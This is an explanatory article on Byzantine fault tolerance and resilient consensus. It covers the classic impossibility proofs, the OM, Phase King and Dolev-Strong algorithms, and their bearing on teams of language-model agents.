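# Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Resilient Consensus for Teams of AI Agents

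## What does it mean for a team to agree when some members may be faulty or hostile?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers or other agents to agree on a decision and act correctly on it even when some members malfunction arbitrarily or lie. The theory dates from the 1970s, when engineers were trying to build computers reliable enough to fly airplanes, and some blockchains now rely on it. It consists largely of theorems. Some prove that a particular algorithm works if few enough members are faulty, and others prove that no algorithm could tolerate more. Teams of AI agents also have to make joint decisions when some members may be unreliable, but AI agents differ in important ways from the computers the theorems describe.

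### A vote among four agents

Suppose four software agents, A, B, C and D, each maintain one copy of a company's database. They must choose whether to upgrade the software tonight or wait. Either plan is fine if everyone follows it, but if some agents upgrade and others wait, the copies stop matching and the company loses data. The agents can communicate only by private message, and they decide by majority vote, with a tie meaning "wait". A and B favor upgrading, C favors waiting, and D is faulty.

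D sends A a vote for upgrading and sends B and C a vote for waiting. Each of the other agents then counts what it has:

| Agent counting | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | D's vote, as received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | upgrade | upgrade | wait | upgrade | 3 to 1, upgrade |
| B | upgrade | upgrade | wait | wait | 2 to 2, wait |
| C | upgrade | upgrade | wait | wait | 2 to 2, wait |

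A upgrades while B and C wait, even though all three counted correctly. A majority vote works only if all the voters count the same ballots, and private messages do not ensure that. A different tie rule would not help. If ties meant "upgrade", D could still split the others in the same way whenever one of them favored upgrading and two favored waiting.

A second round of messages solves the problem. Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked through this case of four members and one fault in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). After the agents exchange votes, each one tells the others what it received. For D's vote, A now has "upgrade" from D itself and "wait" from both B and C, so it takes the majority and records "wait". B has "wait" from D and C and "upgrade" from A, so it also records "wait", and C does the same. All three now have the same list of votes, two for each plan,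 and all three wait.

The method works whatever D sends. When A, B or C votes, each receiver gets the vote directly from the voter and again from at least one other agent that relays it truthfully. At least two of the receiver's three reports are therefore correct, so D cannot misrepresent anyone else's vote. When D votes, the three agents that relay its vote are all truthful, so they all end up with the same three reports and compute the same result. If no two reports match, they all record a default value. If D sends A nothing, A picks a value at random and treats it as D's vote. A team needs at least four members to withstand one member like D, because more than two thirds of the members must be honest, as the next section explains.

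### The terms

A group has *n* members, of which at most *f* may be faulty. Here *n* is 4 and *f* is 1. The other agents do not know which member is faulty, or whether any is.

D has a *Byzantine fault*, meaning that it may do anything. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists this as the most severe of four kinds of corruption, after leaking information, stopping for good, and dropping some messages. Each kind includes the milder ones, so an algorithm that tolerates a Byzantine D also tolerates a D that has only crashed. Theorists usually imagine a single adversary that controls all the faulty members and can coordinate them.

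D *equivocated* in the vote. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) defines equivocation as sending different messages to different members in a round where the protocol requires sending everyone the same one. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) traces the difficulty of the whole problem to the ability to equivocate. If D had been required to post its vote on a board that everyone could read, the simple majority vote would have worked.

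A, B and C are *honest agents*, which means only that they follow the protocol they were assigned. D is faulty because it does not, even if it has better judgment about databases than C and C is wrong that waiting is wise.

*What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) sets out three requirements for a solution. *Agreement* requires that no two honest agents decide on different values, which the first vote above violated. It does not restrict D, which can claim to have decided anything. *Validity* requires that if all the honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value. If A, B and C had all favored upgrading, the team would have to upgrade, regardless of what D sent. Without a validity condition, the agents could satisfy agreement by ignoring the votes and always choosing to wait. Other versions of validity use an outside test instead, such as requiring any plan the team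 adopts to include a backup. *Termination* requires that every honest agent eventually decides, and decisions are final.

This form of validity does not determine the result when the honest agents are split. In the two-round vote, D tipped the team toward waiting, although two of the three honest agents wanted to upgrade. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) accept this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, arguing that a few traitors can change the outcome of a majority vote only when the loyal members are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad.

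Agreement and validity are *safety* properties, which require that the team never make a wrong decision. Termination is a *liveness* property, which requires that the team eventually decide. A team that argues about the upgrade forever satisfies safety but not liveness. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, point out that a safety violation happens at a definite time, such as when B settles on waiting after A has already settled on upgrading. A liveness violation has no such moment, since a team that has not decided yet might still decide later.

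What a team can achieve also depends on how long messages take. In a *synchronous* system there is a known limit on the delay. If the limit is two seconds and the agents' clocks roughly match, A can wait two seconds plus a margin for the clocks and then conclude that D sent nothing. In an *asynchronous* system every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on the delay, so A cannot tell a crashed D from a slow one. As the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) recounts, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that any asynchronous protocol that tolerates even one crashed member has some run that never ends. In a *partially synchronous* system the limit holds only after some unknown time. For example, the four agents might be in a network outage that will end, but they will get no signal when it does.

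Assuming a generous limit on message delay can make a protocol slow. With a limit of ten minutes, it may spend ten minutes waiting for a dead machine. With a limit of a tenth of a second, real networks will sometimes exceed it, and the same vote could reach A just before the deadline and B just after, so that they count different ballots even though nobody lied. A common compromise is to design for partial synchrony and make the protocol safe at all times but live only once the network recovers. During an outage, A, B and C might fail to choose a plan, but they would never choose different ones.

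### Flight computers and Byzantine generals

The problem came out of aviation. In 1973, NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer that could control an airplane's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The computer was named SIFT, short for "software implemented fault tolerance". *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) explains that NASA was studying fuel-saving aircraft that would have much smaller stability margins and depend on their computers to fly safely. SIFT ran each critical task on several processors and typically took a two-out-of-three vote on the results.

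The processors also had to keep their clocks in step, and voting failed here. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reset itself to the median of the three times it read. Suppose clock A is slightly behind clock B, and clock C is faulty, giving A a time slightly earlier than A's own and B a time slightly later than B's own. A and B each already have the median of the times they read, so neither adjusts, and the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails.

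This can happen without anyone lying. Two slightly different detectors can register the same degraded electrical pulse at different times. Wensley and colleagues still designed for the worst conceivable behavior, even where it "may seem unrealistically malicious", because they would exclude only behavior they could prove was sufficiently improbable. Pease and colleagues admit that early in SIFT the designers had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough.

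Lamport writes in his note on the 1980 paper that people on the SIFT project had formulated the problem before he arrived at SRI. He credits Shostak with the four-processor solution and the general impossibility result, and Pease with the extension to larger groups. His own technical contribution was a solution that uses digital signatures.

The name came two years later, in a 1982 paper. In his note on it, Lamport recalls thinking that Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, a puzzle about sharing resources, got more attention than it deserved because it came with a cute story. He wanted a story that would draw similar attention to a problem he considered very important. He took the idea of generals from an existing puzzle, in which two generals could communicate only by unreliable messengers, and made some of his generals traitors. They were Albanian at first because he assumed Albania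 was too closed a society for anyone there to complain. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine.

In the story, several divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals must agree on a common plan by messenger. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a simpler task in which one commander sends an order to the other generals. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. Each general then takes a turn as commander, sending an opinion instead of an order. The database agents did the same when they relayed each vote.

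In 1997, a former Boeing employee told Lamport that the company's passenger-plane designers had accounted for the Byzantine generals problem since coming across the work in 1986. But the employee said Boeing's military and space-station teams had not understood the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What a theorem guarantees

Dwork and colleagues state precisely what it means for an algorithm to tolerate faults. Fix the algorithm, the numbers n and f, the type of fault and the timing assumption. The claim, in the terms used here, is then:

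> Three conditions hold for every set H of at least n − f members, in every run where the members of H follow the algorithm, the other members behave in ways the fault type allows, and messages obey the timing assumption. No two members of H decide differently. Every member of H eventually decides. If all members started with the same value, H decides that value.

A member with a Byzantine fault may do anything, so the claim covers D's trick with the votes and every other trick, including those nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't depend on how likely any of them is. The claim must hold whatever an adversary does after reading the algorithm, when the adversary can choose which members to corrupt, what they send and how long each message takes.

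Tests cannot establish this, since they cover only the behavior somebody tried. Intuition is also unreliable. Lamport and colleagues say they have seen plausible "proofs" of false results about such algorithms, and they know of no area of mathematics or computer science where informal reasoning is more likely to go wrong.

The theorem for f = 1 guarantees agreement only if at most one of the four agents is faulty. If two are faulty, the team may or may not agree. The theorem also doesn't establish whether it is realistic to expect at most one faulty agent. The SIFT engineers needed a separate probability calculation for that, which assumed that hardware faults in different units were uncorrelated. The other agents also have to run the algorithm. If A skips the second round because of a bug, it counts toward f even if it isn't hostile.

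The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the plan is good, for example whether tonight is a good night to upgrade. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from pushing the loyal generals into "a bad plan". They didn't try to formalize this goal, which they found hard because it requires saying what a bad plan is. Instead, they settled for a robust way of combining opinions, such as a majority vote.

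### Teams without a written protocol

A, B, C and D could also be *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model chooses the messages and actions. Such an agent is one kind of *learned policy*, a mapping from observations to actions that comes from training rather than from a hand-written protocol.

In the model of Dwork and colleagues, every processor follows a deterministic protocol, so its current state and the messages it receives determine what it does next. A team of language-model agents may have only a plain-English instruction to discuss the upgrade and settle on a plan. Suppose C finds B's argument persuasive, changes its vote halfway through and never mentions what D told it. It is unclear whether C is honest or counts toward f, because there is no protocol to check its behavior against.

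Two copies of one language model can also answer the same question differently, because such models usually generate text partly at random. A disagreement between them therefore need not mean that either is faulty. SIFT, by contrast, treated any difference between copies of a result as proof of an error, and Lamport and colleagues base majority voting on the assumption that nonfaulty processors given the same input produce the same output.

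The 1982 paper left "bad plan" undefined. Engineers can test whether a flight computer's clock is within a known margin of the others. But people often give language-model agents questions with no such test, such as which design is better or whether a report is sound. A misleading argument from D can then look just like an honest opinion.

The theorems remain true, but all of this puts in doubt whether their conditions hold, above all the condition that the other members run the given algorithm. If A, B and C do not run it in the sense the proofs require, how much of agreement, validity and termination can the team still count on, and how many members like D can it tolerate?

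## Why does agreement need more than two thirds of the members to be honest?

Suppose a team has n members, up to f of them faulty, and the honest ones run a written algorithm. If the members send each other unsigned private messages, some algorithm guarantees agreement, validity and termination when n is at least 3f + 1, and no algorithm does when n is smaller. Four agents can therefore tolerate one faulty member, seven can tolerate two, and a hundred can tolerate 33.

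Pease and colleagues published a proof in 1980 that three processors are not generally enough to tolerate one faulty one. Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed they were, which seemed reasonable because two good processors can outvote a bad one. The example of a commander with two lieutenants shows why that majority is not enough.

### Three generals

The commander orders the two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and at most one of the three generals is a traitor. The lieutenants can compare notes afterwards. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 then reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either of two things may have happened:

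- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander.
- The commander is a traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and his report is true.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both and attack. In the second case, the commander tells Lieutenant 2 to retreat, but Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. For all Lieutenant 2 knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must retreat. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

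This argument comes from Lamport and colleagues, who note that it isn't rigorous. One gap is that it covers only the case where each lieutenant makes one report, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm in which they question each other for many rounds until the liar slips up. Pease and colleagues had already ruled this out with a proof that holds for an unlimited number of rounds, but a later proof is easier to follow.

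### A ring of six agents

In *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) begin by supposing that the algorithm exists. If three database agents, A, B and C, use it to choose between upgrading and waiting, then by assumption it guarantees agreement and validity whichever one of them is faulty.

We now give each agent a second copy, A′, B′ and C′, running the same program, and connect all six in a ring in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′, with C′ linked back to A. A, B and C start in favor of upgrading, and the second copies start in favor of waiting. All six follow the program.

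The program is meant for a team of three, but it can run on the ring because each agent still exchanges messages with one agent of each of the other two names. For instance, C has B on one side and A′ on the other, and it can't tell A′ from A.

The algorithm isn't guaranteed to work in a ring of six. But any two neighbors in the ring receive exactly the messages they could receive in a team of three whose third member is faulty. For example, B hears from A in the ring, and C hears from A′. In a team of three, a faulty A could privately simulate the ring's other four agents, then send B whatever the simulated A sends and C whatever the simulated A′ sends. B and C would then be two honest agents that both started with "upgrade", so they would have to upgrade. They can't tell whether they are in the ring or the team of three, so they upgrade in the ring too.

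The same reasoning works for other pairs of neighbors:

| Neighbors in the ring | Faulty agent that could send them the same messages | What the algorithm guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | A | Both upgrade, because both started with "upgrade" (validity) |
| A′ and B′ | C | Both wait, because both started with "wait" (validity) |
| C and A′ | B | Both make the same decision (agreement) |

The first row shows that C upgrades and the second shows that A′ waits, but the third shows that they must do the same thing. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

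The proof holds for any number of rounds and any message length, even if every message arrives on time. It also doesn't depend on how the program works internally, which matters for agents whose behavior comes from training. The proof does assume that the faulty agent can imitate honest ones. Signatures can prevent this, because a faulty A can't sign messages as B or C.

### Larger teams and weaker goals

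Suppose an algorithm let six agents tolerate two faulty members. Three computers could then run it, each simulating two agents. One faulty computer would corrupt only two agents, which the algorithm tolerates, so the agents on the other two computers would still agree. Each honest computer could adopt its agents' decision, so the three computers would tolerate one fault, which the ring argument shows is impossible.

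The same construction works for any team of three or more agents in which n is at most 3f, because such a team can always be split into three groups of at most f agents. Lamport and colleagues tell it as a story in which each of three Byzantine generals simulates a group of Albanian generals.

Approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander gives. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose resulting time was 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time was 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the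 other was undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times would be at most ten minutes apart, so they could never reach opposite decisions. Since exact agreement among three generals with one traitor is impossible, so is approximate agreement.

Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 Error is Impossible for n≤3f* (2021) weakens the goal in another way by letting an honest agent answer "undecided", as long as no two honest agents make opposite decisions and validity still holds. The ring argument also applies to this goal, because validity forces C to upgrade and A′ to wait, which are opposite decisions.

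### Four generals, message by message

With a third lieutenant, the generals can withstand one traitor by using Lamport and colleagues' algorithm OM(1). "OM" stands for "oral message", a message whose contents the sender completely controls. The algorithm assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a general can tell when an expected message hasn't come. The last assumption requires a known limit on delays, as in a synchronous system.

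Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received from the commander, then takes the majority of the three versions he has, as the database agents did with each vote. A missing order counts as "retreat".

The table lists all the messages in two runs. In the first, a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it. In the second, the commander is the traitor. He sends Lieutenants 1 and 2 different orders and sends Lieutenant 3 nothing.

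| Message | Lieutenant 3 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |
| Commander to Lieutenant 3 | attack | no message |
| Lieutenant 1 to Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 1 to Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 3 | attack | retreat |
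| Lieutenant 3 to Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat |
| Lieutenant 3 to Lieutenant 2 | retreat | retreat |

In the first run, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two orders to attack and one to retreat, so both attack, as the loyal commander wanted. In the second run, all three lieutenants have one order to attack and two to retreat, so all three retreat. A team of three generals lacks the extra truthful report, so Lieutenant 1 would have one order to attack, one to retreat, and no majority.

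### More traitors

With more traitors about, the lieutenants also have to check each other's reports of reports. Lamport and colleagues define the general algorithm, OM(m), in terms of itself, where m is the number of traitors it should withstand:

- In OM(0), the commander sends his order to every lieutenant. Each lieutenant uses the order he receives, or "retreat" if he receives none.
- In OM(m), the commander sends his order to every lieutenant. Each lieutenant then acts as the commander in OM(m − 1) to pass on what he received to the other n − 2 lieutenants. He ends up with n − 1 orders, one directly from the commander and one by way of each other lieutenant, and uses the majority.

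Seven generals can withstand two traitors among them with OM(2), which takes three rounds. In the third round, Lieutenant 2 might tell Lieutenant 3, "Lieutenant 1 told me that the commander ordered him to attack."

To see why this works, suppose first that the commander is a traitor, so at most one of the six lieutenants is too. The lieutenants pass on their orders using OM(1), which works for six generals with one traitor, so all the loyal lieutenants end up with the same six orders and take the same majority.

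If the commander is loyal, two of the six lieutenants may be traitors. OM(1) can't guarantee agreement among six generals with two traitors, but it still delivers a loyal lieutenant's message correctly. When Lieutenant 1 is loyal and passes on his order, each other loyal lieutenant gets five versions of it, one directly from Lieutenant 1, two through loyal lieutenants, and two through lieutenants who may be traitors. At most two versions are false, so the true one has a majority. Each loyal lieutenant therefore has the commander's real order from at least four of the six lieutenants, counting himself, and obeys it. The full proof extends these two cases to any m by induction, provided that n is more than 3m.

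All this checking makes Lamport and colleagues' algorithm expensive. The commander sends n − 1 messages, each of these leads to n − 2 more, each of those leads to n − 3 more, and so on for m + 1 rounds. The total grows roughly as n to the power m + 1:

| Traitors tolerated | Generals needed | Rounds | Messages to send one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |
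| 4 | 13 | 5 | 108,384 |

If the generals are voting, each takes a turn as commander, which multiplies the count by n again.

The problem itself doesn't require so many messages. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues (1982), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication*, soon offered a cheaper method. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Consensus*, a textbook chapter, presents a simple one named Phase King, for choosing between two options. It has f + 1 phases, each with a different member as "king", and each phase has three steps:

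1. Every member announces its current choice to all the others.
2. A member that counts at least n − f announcements of its own choice, including its own, announces that choice again.
3. The king announces a choice, picking one that it heard more than f times in step 2 if there is one. A member keeps its own choice if it counted at least n − f announcements of it in step 2. Otherwise it adopts the king's.

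Here, any n − f members form a *quorum*, a set large enough that its approval counts as the group's decision. Any two quorums share at least n − 2f members. If n is at least 3f + 1, that is more than f members, so at least one of them is honest. An honest member announces the same choice to everyone, so two quorums can't back opposite choices in step 1. All the honest announcements in step 2 are therefore for the same choice.

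At least one of the f + 1 kings is honest, and all the honest members agree by the end of that king's phase. If any honest member keeps its choice in step 3 of that phase, more than f honest members announced that choice in step 2. The king heard them too and announces the same choice, so the honest members all end the phase with it. If no honest member keeps its choice, they all adopt the king's. They then stay in agreement, because in every later phase each one counts at least n − f announcements of its choice.

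Phase King uses fewer messages than OM(4) but takes more rounds. If thirteen generals first receive an order from their commander and then run Phase King on what they received, they need at most 1,632 messages to withstand four traitors. This takes 16 rounds, compared with five for OM(4).

### Gaps in the network and slow decisions

So far, we have assumed that every member can send messages directly to every other. In many networks, messages have to pass through other members, which might alter them. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split it. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that such a network can reach agreement with f faulty members if and only if f is less than a third of all members and the connectivity is at least 2f + 1.

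Ten agents in a ring can't tolerate even one fault, although ten is more than the minimum of four agents. Removing two agents can split a ring, so its connectivity is only 2, and tolerating one fault requires 3. Suppose one agent sends a message to the agent opposite it, with one copy traveling each way around. If a faulty agent on one side alters its copy, the receiver has two conflicting versions and no way to tell which is real. With three separate routes, the faulty agent could alter only one copy, and the majority would be right. In general, if f agents are faulty, 2f + 1 separate routes ensure that at least f + 1 copies arrive unaltered.

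Fischer and Lynch (1982) proved in *A Lower Bound for the Time to Assure Interactive Consistency* that no deterministic algorithm can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds. OM(m) takes exactly m + 1 rounds, so it is as fast as possible in the worst case. This limit holds even if faulty members crash rather than lie, as long as at least two members survive.

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics chapter proves this by having one agent crash in each round. The proof starts with a run in which every agent prefers to wait, then switches the agents' preferences to "upgrade" one at a time. Validity means that the team waits in the first run and upgrades in the last, so some agent A's switch must change the result. If A crashed before sending anything, the others would never learn its preference, and the result would be the same in the runs just before and after its switch. So A's crash changes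 the result in at least one of those two runs.

Now suppose A crashes partway through sending its first messages. The result differs depending on whether A reaches all the agents or none, so at some point between those cases, reaching one more agent, B, changes the result. In round 2, B can crash before telling anyone, and the argument repeats. After f rounds and f crashes, one surviving agent may have received the decisive message while another hasn't. They could reach different decisions if they stopped there, so they need at least one more round.

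According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), randomized protocols can reach agreement in a constant number of rounds on average. An unlucky run can still take f + 1 rounds, but the probability of this becomes exponentially small.

### Can randomness get around the one-third limit?

Random choices help only to a point when too many members are faulty, even though an adversary that knows the program can't predict the honest members' coin flips. Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, report an unpublished result by Karlin and Yao that when a third or more of the members may be faulty, no protocol can guarantee more than a 2/3 chance of achieving both agreement and validity. With three members and one fault, a protocol can achieve exactly 2/3.

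Decentralized Thoughts uses the ring of six to show that the failure probability is at least 1/3. Suppose a protocol fails with probability at most ε, whatever the adversary does. Then C upgrades with probability at least 1 − ε, and A′ waits with probability at least 1 − ε. Both happen with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and then C and A′ disagree. But disagreement is a failure, so its probability is at most ε. Therefore 1 − 2ε is at most ε, which means ε is at least 1/3.

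Karlin and Yao assumed that in each round the traitors must send their messages before seeing what the honest members send. Graham and Yao let the traitors see the honest members' messages first. They proved that with three generals, one of them a traitor, the best guaranteed chance of reaching agreement is then (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Call this number p. To achieve it, the commander sends an order to both lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 decides to obey his order with probability p and otherwise to do the opposite, and he tells Lieutenant 2 his decision. If the decision matches Lieutenant 2's order, Lieutenant 2 obeys that order. If it doesn't, he obeys his order with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. When a traitorous commander sends opposite orders, the lieutenants disagree only if both obey their orders, which has probability p². They therefore agree with probability 1 − p²,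 which equals p because p satisfies p² = 1 − p. If a lieutenant is the traitor instead, the loyal one obeys the commander with probability at least p.

Neither figure would be good enough for a flight computer. If a team has an independent 2/3 chance of success on each decision, its chance of succeeding on ten in a row is less than 2 percent.

### What the limit means for a particular team

When n is at least 3f + 1, at least one algorithm works against every adversary, but other procedures may fail. The team of four database agents had enough honest members, but its one-round majority vote still failed. When n is at most 3f, every algorithm has some adversary that can defeat it, but a team's actual faulty members may not attack that way.

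In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) observed both with language-model agents. They asked 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and added hostile agents that tried to prevent agreement. In theory, some algorithm would let 15 honest agents withstand up to seven hostile ones. These agents had only an instruction to move toward the bulk of the other proposals, and they often failed with far fewer hostile agents. In one set of trials, with ten for each setting, they agreed seven times with no hostile agents, once with two hostile agents, and three times with four. With so few trials the exact rates are uncertain, but the agents clearly had trouble agreeing even without interference.

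Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. It removed as many from each end as there were hostile agents. With the filter, the honest agents agreed nearly every time, even with more than seven hostile agents.

That doesn't contradict the theorem, because these attacks were weak. The hostile agents didn't know about the filter and proposed numbers toward the extremes, where it removes proposals. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest agents' range. The hostile agents also never equivocated, since they sent the same number to everyone. In the ring argument, the faulty A has to send B and C messages from two different simulated agents, and the experiment didn't test the filter against that kind of attack.

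## What do signed messages change, and what do they leave unchanged?

When members exchange unsigned messages, two of them can accuse each other "without proof", as Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) puts it, and a third can't tell whom to trust. A digital signature can supply the proof. The signer computes it from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If D signs "upgrade" for A and "wait" for B in the same vote, A and B can discover that D equivocated by comparing messages, then show both to C as proof.

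### Three generals again

Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures, so traitors can share keys and sign for one another.

With unsigned messages, Lieutenant 1 could not decide what to do when he had an order to attack and Lieutenant 2 said the commander had told him to retreat. With signed messages, Lieutenant 2 has to produce a retreat order with the commander's signature on it. If the commander is loyal, he signed no such order, so Lieutenant 1 ignores the claim and attacks.

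If a traitorous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants pass them on and both end up with both orders. They know he is a traitor because only he could have signed them. They then follow a rule fixed in advance for this case, such as "retreat". Three generals can therefore withstand one traitor.

### Chains of signatures

Forwarding signed orders isn't enough to guarantee agreement, because a traitor can send an order too late for it to be forwarded. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) illustrates this with a flawed two-round protocol. The commander sends a signed order in round 1, and the lieutenants forward it in round 2. A lieutenant who has seen exactly one order obeys it, and otherwise he retreats. A traitorous commander can send nothing in round 1, then send Lieutenant 1 a signed order to attack in round 2. Lieutenant 1 attacks,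 but he has no round left to tell Lieutenant 2, who retreats.

In 1983, Dolev and Strong published a protocol that avoids this problem by demanding more signatures as time passes. It runs for f + 1 rounds:

1. In round 1, the sender signs a value and sends it to everyone.
2. An agent accepts a value in round k only if it comes with valid signatures from k different agents, starting with the sender.
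3. If an agent accepts a new value before the last round, it adds its own signature and sends the result to everyone in the next round. It does this for at most two values, since two are enough to show that the sender is faulty.
4. After round f + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one value decides on it. An agent that has accepted none, or more than one, decides on a default.

Suppose D is the sender, C is its accomplice, and A and B are honest. Here f is 2, so there are three rounds. C and D want A to upgrade while B hears nothing and waits by default. If they both sign "upgrade" and send it to A in round 2, A accepts it, adds a third signature and sends it to B in round 3, where B accepts it too. If they hold the message back until round 3, A rejects it because it has only two signatures, and they can't get a third without A or B.

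The same reasoning covers any number of faulty agents. If an honest agent accepts a value before the last round, it forwards the value and the other honest agents accept it one round later. If it accepts a value in the last round, the value has f + 1 signatures. At most f come from faulty agents, so at least one honest agent signed it and sent it to everyone. The argument still holds with the limit of two values, because if the sender signs more than two, every honest agent still receives at least two and chooses the default. An honest sender signs only one value, so every honest agent decides on that one.

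Lamport and colleagues had already proposed a very similar algorithm. But Decentralized Thoughts notes that their description doesn't explicitly require the lieutenants to reject a short chain that arrives late.

Signatures greatly reduce the number of messages. Thirteen generals facing four traitors need at most 312 messages to send one order, because each general sends at most two values to the twelve others. Without signatures, OM(4) needs 108,384. Signed messages are longer, since each can carry up to five signatures. Signatures don't reduce the number of rounds in the worst case, as Dolev and Strong proved that f + 1 rounds are still necessary with f traitors. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* presents a randomized alternative for teams with an honest majority. It takes ten rounds on average, regardless of team size, if the adversary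 chooses in advance which members to corrupt.

The protocol depends on timing, since the same message can be valid in round 2 and invalid in round 3. An agent that was offline can't check the result afterwards by reading the others' messages, because a signature doesn't prove when a message arrived.

A faulty agent can also take a message that an honest agent signed in one run of a protocol and use it in another. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that if a team runs even two signed protocols at once with the same keys, and nothing distinguishes the runs, the team can't tolerate a third or more of its members being faulty. The usual remedy is to include in every signed message a label unique to the decision it belongs to.

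### Broadcast and agreement are different tasks

Dolev and Strong's protocol solves *broadcast*, in which one sender has a value and every honest member must end up with the same one. It works with any number of faulty members. Even if 98 of 100 are faulty, the two honest ones will decide on the same value, and if the sender is honest, that will be the value it sent.

In the database vote, every agent starts with its own preference, and validity requires that if all the honest agents want the same plan, that plan wins. This task needs an honest majority even with signatures. Suppose A and B sign votes for upgrading, C and D sign votes for waiting, and all four follow the protocol. A and B can't rule out that C and D are faulty and only pretending to prefer waiting. Validity would then require A and B to upgrade, so they upgrade. C and D have the same doubt about A and B, so they wait. But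 if all four are honest, they have failed to agree. Signatures don't help because nobody has forged anything or equivocated.

An honest majority is also enough when messages arrive on time. In the construction in Katz's lecture notes, every member broadcasts its vote and then takes the majority. Broadcast ensures that all the honest members count the same votes, and if they all voted the same way, they outnumber the rest.

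Consensus and broadcast are easy to confuse because researchers have called both "Byzantine agreement". Dwork and colleagues list signed, synchronous consensus as possible with any number of faults, but they explain that this form of validity is then achievable only if a distinguished sender signs everyone's initial values. That makes the task much closer to broadcast.

Vaidya and Tseng (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication*, summarize what the second task requires when links between members work in both directions:

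| Timing and goal | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, exact agreement | n > 3f and connectivity > 2f | n > 2f and connectivity > f |
| Asynchronous, approximate agreement | n > 3f and connectivity > 2f | n > 3f and connectivity > f |

With signatures, the ring of ten agents can tolerate one faulty agent instead of none. That agent can block a message in one direction around the ring, but the message still arrives from the other direction, and the receiver can check that it is genuine. In the asynchronous case, signatures reduce only the connectivity requirement, so more than two thirds of the agents must still be honest.

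### Why late messages bring back the one-third limit

Suppose that A, B and C sign all their messages, that one of them may be faulty, and that the network may delay messages for an unknown time before it recovers. The team needs to be able to decide in both of these situations:

- C has crashed, and A and B both want to upgrade. They can't wait for C forever, so at some point, say within an hour, they upgrade.
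- A has crashed, and B and C both want to wait. Within an hour, they decide to wait.

Now suppose that nobody has crashed, but B is faulty and the network delays all messages between A and C for more than an hour. A wants to upgrade and C wants to wait. B acts toward A as it would if C had crashed and A and B both wanted to upgrade. It acts toward C as it would if A had crashed and B and C both wanted to wait. So A upgrades and C waits. B's signatures would prove that it equivocated, but A and C see that proof only after they have decided.

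Dwork and colleagues use this argument to prove that signatures don't improve the limit under partial synchrony. For larger teams, they divide the members into three groups of at most f each, which act as A, B and C.

The limit also follows from how quorums overlap. Because f members may have crashed, a team must be able to act on the approval of n − f. In a team of three, a quorum is two members. A and B form one quorum, B and C form another, and the only member they share is B, which may be faulty. In a team of four, a quorum is three members, and any two quorums share at least two. The quorums {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share B and C. At most one of those is faulty, and the honest one won't approve two conflicting plans, so only one plan can get a quorum. For the same reason, larger teams need n to be at least 3f + 1, as with Phase King.

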